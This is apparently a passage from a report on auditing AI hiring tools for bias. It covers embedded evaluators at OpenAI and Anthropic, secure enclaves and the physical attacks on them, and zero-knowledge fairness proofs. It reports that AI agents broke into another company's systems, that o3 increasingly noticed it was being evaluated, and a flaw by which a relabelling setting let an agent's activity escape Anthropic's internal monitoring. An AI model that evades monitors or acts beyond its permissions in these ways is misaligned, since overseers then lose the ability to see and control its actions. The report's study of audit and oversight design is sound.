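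These combinations suit tests for dangerous capabilities better than they suit fairness audits. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the health algorithm by using detailed records, without access to the algorithm's weights. An auditor doing similar work would want first-level access to the model but close to third-level information. A fairness auditor should therefore negotiate model access, information and time separately.

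### METR's two assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the system monitored only traffic it labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one software setting altered the label, so an agent's activity could go unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that the system was not monitoring subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. Anthropic fixed this second flaw in less than a day.

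This is good evidence that an insider can find faults that outsiders would miss. A developer could cheat in a fairness audit by sending the auditor's queries to an approved model and everyone else's to another. That would require similar software to tell the queries apart, and an embedded auditor could look for it.

The terms were tighter when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, up from the two originally planned, and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

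### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication.

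OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is to examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

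*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scopes of work for two other outside organisations, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, and has provisionally agreed to also assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

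Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in a task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

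The assessors' rights to publish differ. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the two reports it will write, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both assessors may say publicly how such restrictions affected their conclusions.

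### The dispute over access

Many safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

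OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September.

Apollo complained less than three weeks after the announcement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Both statements could be true, since OpenAI's list does not show how much of each kind of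 material Apollo can see.

Apollo could complain openly because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. That right seems valuable because it makes a narrow audit less likely to be mistaken for a thorough one, but it does not give the auditor more access. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little without enough access, resources and influence over the company's decisions.

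### How these terms would affect a fairness audit

A company with a broad right to redact "non-public information" could remove the main result of a fairness audit, because the difference between two groups' selection rates is non-public until somebody publishes it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. A fairness auditor should also agree with the company in advance that it cannot redact selection rates, sample sizes or margins of error.

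Apollo's rule on conversations could also hinder a fairness audit. Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that a model learned to rate CVs from the scores of one client's managers. That might explain a disparity, but under such a rule the auditor could not publish it without the company's confirmation or separate evidence. The auditor would do well to ask for the training records straight away.

Security concerns justify withholding some evidence. Apollo Research argues that a third party can review sensitive internals and report only the conclusion. This may be enough when an auditor looks for a representation of race inside a closed model, because publishing the activations would add little for most readers. A conclusion alone is a poor substitute for publishing the results of tests with matched pairs of CVs, which other auditors could try to repeat.

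### No place for a fairness auditor

None of the four scopes that OpenAI and its assessors have published mentions discrimination, and none of the four assessors is a civil-rights organisation. OpenAI says the first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's earlier work at Anthropic and OpenAI covered agent monitoring and behaviour. OpenAI's examples of outside tests on GPT-5 covered autonomy, deception, laboratory work and cyberattacks.

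One explanation is that fairness auditors have less need to work inside AI developers. Charnock and colleagues focused on developers' internal use of AI partly because outsiders can't assess it without employee-like access. A fairness auditor can measure a hiring tool's selection rates from the employer's records, which the auditor would not get by working at OpenAI. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues also support this explanation, because extra queries improved estimates of a fairness gap more than extra access did.

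But some fairness questions need an insider, especially before release. Only the developer can show how a closed model represents race, which model it serves to which customers, or whether the model refuses more requests from people who write in a particular dialect. An embedded auditor could investigate all of these without taking a copy of the weights off-site.

The developers' priorities probably explain more. The pledges followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so it made sense to begin with agents and monitoring. Evaluators are also scarce, but fairness tests need not take much of their time. An assessor already on site could run several hundred matched pairs of CVs on each version of a model before release.

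The third possibility is that companies choose assessors who will examine something other than bias. OpenAI picked the organisations, set out the areas in advance and approves the individual staff. It also has a legal reason to be wary of a bias audit. Charnock and colleagues mention a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and someone suing over discrimination might obtain an audit in the same way. But reports on safety failures carry the same risk, and OpenAI still invited safety assessors.

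On this evidence, need and priority are enough to explain why the first pilots left fairness out. They would be a weaker excuse for leaving it out of a permanent scheme. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask companies to embed several organisations across a range of risk areas. If the companies alone choose the risk areas, they can still leave out those that are awkward for them. A regulator or an accreditation body could choose some of the organisations instead.

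### A few insiders or many outsiders

The argument for embedding evaluators with developers is that some faults can't be detected from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Training can also change what later tests reveal. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. If a model learned to treat applicants more equally whenever it recognised a test, its earlier versions might show the change.

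Critics reply that embedded auditors soon stop being independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors to join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise their new friends. He still thinks auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them.

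Money is another threat to independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says embedded organisations should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts somewhat in its favour.

Bank supervisors have long had to deal with capture. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, as well as rotating staff and having colleagues outside the company review the findings. Rotation is difficult while so few people can do the work, and each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Outside review seems the easiest to adopt now.

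A simple calculation shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose that an insider has an 80% chance of finding a certain fault and each outsider has a 20% chance. If the outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one of *m* outsiders finds it is

1 − 0.8^m

Eight outsiders have an 83% chance of finding the fault, slightly better than the insider's 80%. If the company keeps half of the insider's findings out of the public report, the public hears of the fault only 40% of the time, and even three outsiders do better, at 49%.

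These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. For a fault like the one in Anthropic's monitoring, each outsider's chance of finding it may be close to zero, in which case adding more outsiders helps very little. Outsiders who all use the same public test will also tend to miss the same things. But a disparity in how a model scores CVs is usually visible from outside, and auditors who write their own CVs for different jobs and countries are likely to catch different faults. The case for many outsiders is therefore much stronger for fairness than for the dangers the current pilots address.

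Outsiders have another advantage. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied the user's apparent identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an auditor whose prompts reveal that they work at OpenAI may get slightly more cautious answers than an ordinary employer would.

It would make sense for outsiders to do most of the measurement and for embedded auditors to do only the work that outsiders can't. If several outsiders found that a model gave lower scores to CVs from one group, an embedded auditor could look for the cause and check that the developer had given them all access to the same model. The outsiders' results would help determine what the embedded auditor investigates, making it harder for the company to steer the audit.

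### Lessons from secure research rooms

National statistics offices have a longer history of supervised access. Economists and health researchers want to study individual tax, employment and medical records, which the offices cannot publish. Britain's Office for National Statistics, among others, organises access around the "five safes":

- *Safe people*: researchers complete training and obtain accreditation.
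- *Safe projects*: a panel checks that the research serves the public.
- *Safe settings*: researchers work in a controlled room or through a locked-down remote connection, and cannot download anything.
- *Safe data*: staff remove names and other direct identifiers beforehand.
- *Safe outputs*: staff check every table before it leaves.

The controls on people and settings transfer easily, and frontier developers have begun to use similar ones. Accreditation would also save time, because one body could vet a fairness auditor for several companies. Companies would then find it harder to justify requiring their own approval of staff, unless there was a specific conflict of interest.

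The checks on outputs are the most useful model for a fairness audit, because they follow written rules. A common rule of thumb withholds any figure that describes fewer than 10 people. In DCWP's worked example, the screener selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, so an auditor could not take the figure of 7 out of the room, but could take out the figures for larger groups. An AI developer could adopt similar rules that allow auditors to take out selection rates for groups above a minimum size, but not weights or activations. The checker would not need to consider whether a result was embarrassing.

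A statistics office has little to lose if a researcher finds a large pay gap between men and women, but an AI company that checks an auditor's results has a conflict of interest because the findings are about the company. Someone outside the company should therefore apply the rules, or at least hear appeals. Europe's scheme for platform data partly does this by having a regulator vet the researchers and settle disputes over access.

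Slow approval is also a problem. A statistics project can take months to approve, which matters little when the records describe last year's wages. But an AI developer may replace its model in that time, so it would have to keep an unchanged copy for the auditor and show how the current version differs.

Even a well-run room protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, because the developer owns the machines, as OpenAI does in Transluce's pilot. An auditor who wants to keep the test CVs secret needs machines that the developer cannot monitor.

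## Secure enclaves: testing a model that neither side hands over

The developer of a dangerous model will not want to put its weights on an auditor's computer, and an auditor with secret test CVs will not want to put them on the developer's. Both can instead use a *secure enclave*, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. The enclave keeps its memory encrypted, so neither side can look inside, even if it operates the machine.

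### How an enclave works

Chip makers built enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company without fully trusting it. Such a company could read a customer's data, or could run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the same hardware can protect two customers from each other. With a developer and a fairness auditor, it would work roughly like this:

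1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented machine. The processor creates a fresh encryption key that no software can read, and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. As the software loads, each layer takes a *measurement* of the next one before starting it. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor signs the measurements with a key that comes from secrets built into the chip. This signed statement is the *attestation*. Both sides check that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the measurements match the software they expected, and that the statement includes a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
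4. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The developer uses it to encrypt the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the CVs and the code that scores the answers. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the model on the CVs and releases the agreed result, such as the selection rates for men and women.
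7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key, so nobody can recover what was in its memory.

A measurement is useful only if both sides know which software it identifies. Trask and colleagues solve this by using public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical copy with the same measurement. If the operator has substituted other software, one honest person who rebuilds the code can expose the substitution.

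The program that runs a model reveals much of the model's design, so the code may be secret, which makes it harder to review. Each side can black out the sensitive parts, and the enclave's software then checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The auditor doesn't learn what the hidden code calculates but knows that it can't pass the CVs to the developer.

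The approved list doesn't restrict the result, which is supposed to leave the enclave. Audit code that can read the weights could in principle hide pieces of them in its output. A developer should therefore insist on a small, fixed format for the results, such as a table of selection rates.

### Whom each side still has to trust

Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, which holds the keys used to certify genuine chips and writes the lowest layer of software. That software is closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild it, but every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to use against one particular auditor. Both sides must also trust their own reviewers to notice a dangerous line of code, and any outside service they use to check the attestation.

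The side that starts the enclave gets no special access to its contents, though it can switch the machine off. Trask and colleagues argue that the machine's operator would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the enclave's protection. Later attacks showed that an operator with physical access to the machine may not need the manufacturer's help.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes enclaves for public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. Attestation would show that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but Bicakci stresses that it would not show that the assessment was fair. In a fairness audit, the evidence about fairness comes from the test cases and the measure, and the enclave only makes it credible that the auditor applied them to the model being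 audited.

### Three tests, from GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used public stand-ins for their secrets. OpenMined ran the trial with GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The enclave was on a rented Microsoft machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models).

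With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving code. The trial provides useful evidence about procedure but little evidence about security, because neither side had anything secret to protect. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture.

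In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a newer model but slower hardware. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic content, and compared the cost with that of running the model outside an enclave.

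| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The cost differs by a factor of about 48 between the first row and the last, for two reasons. The enclave made the work 5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2 times as expensive, mostly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU made it 2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7 times as expensive, an increase unrelated to enclaves.

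At these speeds, an audit the size of Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring study, with 48,048 queries and 200-token answers, would take about 60 days in the enclave and 13 hours on the GPU. Auditors of language models would therefore use an enclave with a GPU if one were available.

The model also had to be small enough to fit in the enclave, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed model on the GPU answered 58.9% correctly. They suggest that a developer could prove the compressed model came from the original, and that the audit could then count as an approximation for both. Relying on that approximation is risky for a fairness audit, because compression could change the gap between groups even if it barely changes average accuracy.

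The more valuable part of their work would stop a developer from passing the audit with one model and serving another, as long as the whole service ran in enclaves. After the audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the fingerprints of the model, the audit code and the test data to the result. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave loads only weights whose fingerprint matches the record, and signs each reply.

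The third test was the first in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested it with prompts that no model had processed, from a reserve set belonging to the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

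Neither the technical report nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined include scores, so readers can't tell how the model performed or whether it gave the same answers in the enclave as in Google's ordinary service.

The pilot was also not a fairness audit. AVERI's prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm, violent crime and hate speech. Hate speech prompts are usually used to check whether a model will write something hateful. To measure disparities, testers would have to make the same request about different groups, or in different dialects, and compare the answers.

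Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the pilot. Google would have had to rewrite much of Gemini's code to use only open-source components, which was too much work for the project. AVERI therefore accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code and that the enclave couldn't ensure that all of it was on the approved list. Outsiders couldn't build an identical copy of the operating system, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

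Google owned the model, ran the machine and vouched for the enclave. AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from Google but had to trust Google to protect them. Google took a much smaller risk, since its weights never left its own cloud. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a developer can protect its weights during an audit than that an auditor can protect its test.

### Attacks by someone who can reach the machine

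An attack disclosed in October 2025 makes the choice of host much more important. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with physical access to a server can defeat both Intel's and AMD's enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. On Intel machines, the researchers extracted signing keys and could then forge attestations that looked genuine and up to date. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work without any protection.

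An attacker who can do this can read the secrets in an enclave and lie about what the enclave ran. The lying is worse for an auditor, because a developer could run a fairer model on an ordinary computer and present its output as the attested output of the real model.

AMD and Intel do not accept that this is a flaw for them to fix. AMD announced in a security notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. Intel kept its similar position in its own notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). Their position is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but much less reassuring for an auditor whose opponent owns the data centre.

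Chuang and colleagues expect the problem to last, because Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing chips with a software update. Recent countermeasures therefore try to establish where a machine is. The simplest uses a list of individual chips known to be in secure buildings, and the enclave's users send secrets only to those chips.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a more flexible version. The data centre's operator signs a certificate for each chip's unique number. Before sending anything, the auditor checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. An attacker with a server at home would fail this check even with a stolen signing key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one meant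 for cloud companies.

All of these schemes identify who runs the machine. They don't help if that organisation is the attacker, a case that Sakurai explicitly leaves out. Each possible host of an audit therefore leaves somebody exposed:

| Host | What a physical attack could do | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reveal the test CVs and falsify the result | Auditor |
| Auditor | Reveal the weights | Developer, and the public if the model is dangerous |
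| Independent cloud company | Any of these | Both sides, if the company or its staff attack |

The auditor's loss is easier to repair. If the developer reads the test CVs, the auditor can write new ones, and repeating some queries through ordinary customer accounts can expose a falsified result. The developer cannot undo the theft of its weights from the auditor's building. Even if the developer trusts the auditor, a burglar could mount the same attack. Developers therefore have good reason to refuse to let an auditor host a dangerous model, even in an enclave.

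An independent cloud company looks like the best compromise, provided that it proves where the machine is. But if the developer owns a large cloud business, an independent host may well be a competitor. Google, for example, might not want to put Gemini's weights in a rival's data centre. Staff from both sides could instead guard a machine in a locked room during the test.

### Speed and scale

Enclaves with GPUs have removed most of the overhead that Schnabl and colleagues measured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with and without enclave protection. MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures. They note that NVIDIA reports similar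 results, though NVIDIA sells the chips.

The software has to suit the enclave. A smaller model on a single GPU lost 34 to 39% with the standard version of one popular program. Changes to the software cut the loss to under 1% in a test with another model.

The loss of speed is also relatively large when answers are short. On eight GPUs, it was about 1% when the model wrote 2,048 tokens and 14% when it wrote 256. A fairness auditor who asks for a yes or a no would get even shorter answers, so the loss would probably be at the high end of this range. That is still manageable, since a 14% loss of speed turns a ten-hour audit into one of less than twelve hours.

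Training on eight GPUs typically lost 10 to 13%. An auditor could therefore use an enclave to check whether a model still treats groups equally after further training.

It is less clear whether this would work for the largest models. The eight GPUs had 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or about 1,460 in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, leaving some room for the calculations. A much larger model would have to run on several machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure that, but they expect it to be difficult because the protection blocks the fast direct connection between a GPU's memory and the network. They also didn't measure how long an enclave takes to start and produce its attestation, or test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

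Signing the results adds more time. *Laminator* (2024) proposed model cards whose claims come with attestations, and demonstrated them with an older Intel enclave. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models of up to 8 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The system takes fingerprints of the model, the test data and the result, and signs them together. On a general knowledge benchmark, fingerprinting and signing took between 1% and 11% of the total time, in addition to any time added by the enclave itself. The higher figures came from leaving the test data on disk, where the system has to fingerprint each record as it reads it.

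Proving answers in batches adds much less time per answer than proving them individually. With Llama-3.1-8B, answering a single prompt took 15 seconds without a proof and 43 with one, mostly because the system had to fingerprint the whole model. A session of 50 prompts took 227 seconds without a proof and 256 with one. A vendor that screens CVs in large batches could therefore attach a proof to its decisions without adding much time.

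The same system can prove a statistic about a dataset without revealing the records. A developer could use it to show what share of the successful candidates in its training data were women. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this kind of proof on a collection of novels, but did not test a fairness measure. The developer would also need to prove that it trained the model on that dataset, which requires running the training in an enclave. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this with GPT-2, which is much smaller than a frontier model.

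### A fairness audit in an enclave

Researchers have calculated fairness measures in enclaves, but with much simpler models. *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2022) describes a system for a regulator, a company with a model, and several organisations that supply test data. One enclave collects the data, including each person's group. The company's model makes predictions in a second enclave, and a third calculates the differences between groups in selection and error rates. If the model passes, the regulator's enclave issues a certificate, which customers can check before they use the model.

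Park and colleagues tested the certification step on real datasets with an Intel enclave, using only ordinary processors, and found that it added little computing time. They also examined what happens if a data supplier misreports people's groups, which an enclave can't prevent because it protects records whether or not they are true.

For a hiring tool built on a closed language model, an audit could combine these methods as follows:

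1. The auditor, the developer and the vendor agree on the measure, the tolerance and the smallest group for which the enclave may release a figure.
2. An independent host starts the enclave. All three parties check the attestation and the location of the machine.
3. The developer uploads the weights, the vendor uploads its instructions and cut-off, and the auditor uploads matched pairs of CVs.
4. The enclave runs the complete tool on each CV and counts the selections in each group. The individual answers stay inside.
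5. The enclave releases the counts, signed together with the fingerprints of the weights, instructions, cut-off, CVs and audit code.
6. After the audit, the vendor runs its live service in enclaves too, and attaches the same fingerprints to each real decision.

Keeping the model's answers inside the enclave would protect the developer more than the Gemini pilot did. In that pilot, AVERI's staff received the answers and had to assess them by hand, because deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement. A fairness audit is in this respect easier to run in an enclave than a safety test, since counting how many women a tool selects requires no such judgement.

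An employer could also upload records of past applicants, and the auditor would get the selection rates without seeing anyone's file. This might satisfy the European rule against other parties accessing sensitive data used to look for bias, although a court would have to decide whether running an auditor's code on the data counts as access.

Researchers have demonstrated most of these steps separately:

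| Part of the audit | Closest demonstration | Still undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the weights and the test from each other | The Gemini pilot | An independent host; code that the auditor can fully check |
| Including the vendor's instructions and cut-off | Bicakci's design for grant applications | A working system with a separate developer and vendor |
| Calculating the gap between groups | Park and colleagues, with simple models | A closed language model on GPUs |
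| Signing the result | Schnabl and colleagues; Chantasantitam and colleagues | A frontier model |
| Tying later decisions to the audited tool | The same two groups, with models of up to 8 billion parameters | A live hiring service |

White-box tests are further off. An auditor could in principle repeat Karvonen and Marks's edit on a closed model inside an enclave and release only the gap before and after the edit. But the Gemini pilot only involved sending prompts and collecting responses. Tracing a bias usually takes many attempts, and the auditor would have to write the code using a mock model, without seeing the real activations. If each new version took as long to agree on as the code in the 2024 trial, twenty versions would need about nine hours of joint meetings. Trask and colleagues also think the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review rather than computing power. The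 two sides could save time by approving a general set of tests in advance and letting the auditor vary the details.

A black-box fairness audit could happen much sooner. A first trial might need only a few hundred matched pairs of CVs. The developer and the auditor could run these through a closed model at an independent host, then publish the gap in results within the pairs.

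## Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

An auditor who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. A *zero-knowledge proof* requires neither kind of trust. The developer runs the model on its own computers, keeps the weights there, and sends the auditor the result with a mathematical proof that it is correct.

### How the protocol works

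Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a protocol for language models. For a hiring model, it would go like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the model's architecture, the measure of fairness and the range of acceptable results.
2. The developer sends the auditor a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test CVs and send them to the developer.
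4. The developer runs the model on the CVs and returns the result, with a proof that the committed weights produce it.
5. The auditor checks the proof, and passes the model if the proof is valid and the result is in range.

The commitment must be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out the weights from it, and *binding*, so that the developer can't later find different weights that match it.

The proof needs three properties. *Completeness* means an honest developer with a true result can always convince the auditor. *Soundness* means a dishonest developer has almost no chance of passing off a false result. Liang and colleagues put that chance at about 1 in 2¹²⁷ for their smaller models, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Zero knowledge* means the auditor learns the result and nothing else about the weights.

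An auditor can check billions of calculations without repeating them. Much of a language model's computation consists of long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single number. Suppose the developer claims that four hidden numbers (2, 3, 5 and 1) add up to 11. The developer sends the auditor the line 5 + X, which equals the total of the first two numbers at X = 0 and the total of the last two at X = 1. The auditor checks that 5 + 6 = 11, picks a random X, say 4, and asks the developer to justify the line's value there, which is 9.

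A developer who had claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different line, and two different lines meet in at most one point. In zkLLMPoT the auditor picks from about 2²⁵⁵ values, so a false claim almost certainly leads to another false claim in the next round. In the last round, the auditor checks what remains against the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. The full protocol also masks the developer's messages with random numbers to avoid revealing the weights.

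### Why the commitment comes first

A valid proof can be worthless if the developer sees the test before committing to a model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine published schemes for proving properties such as accuracy and fairness, and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable to a developer who prepares for the test. In their experiments on three datasets, models passed with a gap in selection rates between two groups that was close to 0 on the audit data, but the gap was close to 1 for other people from the same population. A gap of 1 means the model selects everybody in one group and nobody in the other.

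The developer in these attacks chose training data to suit the test instead of forging a proof. The finished model then behaved well on the audit cases and badly elsewhere. The attack often worked even when the developer knew only part of the audit data, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect it. Most of the experiments used decision trees, though preliminary tests suggest that the attack also works on neural networks.

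The order of steps in the protocol above solves this problem. Luck and colleagues prove that if the developer commits first and the auditor then draws fresh cases at random, a model that passes will very probably behave similarly on the rest of the population. For accuracy, 10,000 cases are enough to show that the true error rate is no more than four percentage points above the agreed limit, with less than a 0.1% chance of a wrong verdict. Narrowing that margin to two points takes 40,000 cases. Testing a fairness gap to the same standard would take more cases, because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group.

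This rules out public benchmarks, and it rules out reusing a test that the developer has already seen.

### From one applicant to a whole population

The early systems proved different statements about fairness, so their growth in scale can be misleading. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave each applicant a certificate of *individual fairness*, the principle that a model should treat similar people alike. The certificate contains a distance, ε, and shows that the applicant would have received the same decision with a different sex, for example, even if their other characteristics had also changed by up to ε. To find ε, the program tries each possible value of the sensitive trait, measures how far the applicant is from the nearest point where the decision changes, and takes the smallest distance. It reports a cautious underestimate because proving the exact distance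 would take much more computation.

On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons. The certificates also provide little information about selection rates. If the model penalises something more common among women, such as a career break, the employer could select far more men than women even though every applicant has a good certificate.

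In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) have since proved similar statements for networks with 2.9 million parameters in five minutes. Their system, PANDA, bounds each neuron's response between two straight lines. It searches for suitable lines outside the proof, where calculation takes less computing power, and proves only that the lines it found are valid.

Measuring group fairness requires many decisions, and proving that the model made each one would be slow. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) therefore does this only for a random sample of real customers' decisions. Each customer who gets a decision sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the query and the answer. The developer later proves that the gap between groups across all the recorded decisions is within the tolerance, which only takes counting. It then proves that the committed model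 gave the answers in the sample, and that the sampled records match the customers' fingerprints.

If the sample contains ν decisions from each group, and the developer's cheating has shifted the gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With a sample of 3,800 decisions from each group (7,600 in all), a developer who shifted the gap by one percentage point would escape detection about five times in a billion, and one who shifted it by a quarter of a point would escape less than 1% of the time. The sample can stay the same size whether the model has ten thousand customers or ten million. Each customer exchange took about a quarter of a second, compared with about four minutes for FairProof on a network with 130 parameters. The audit itself took about 83 minutes for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

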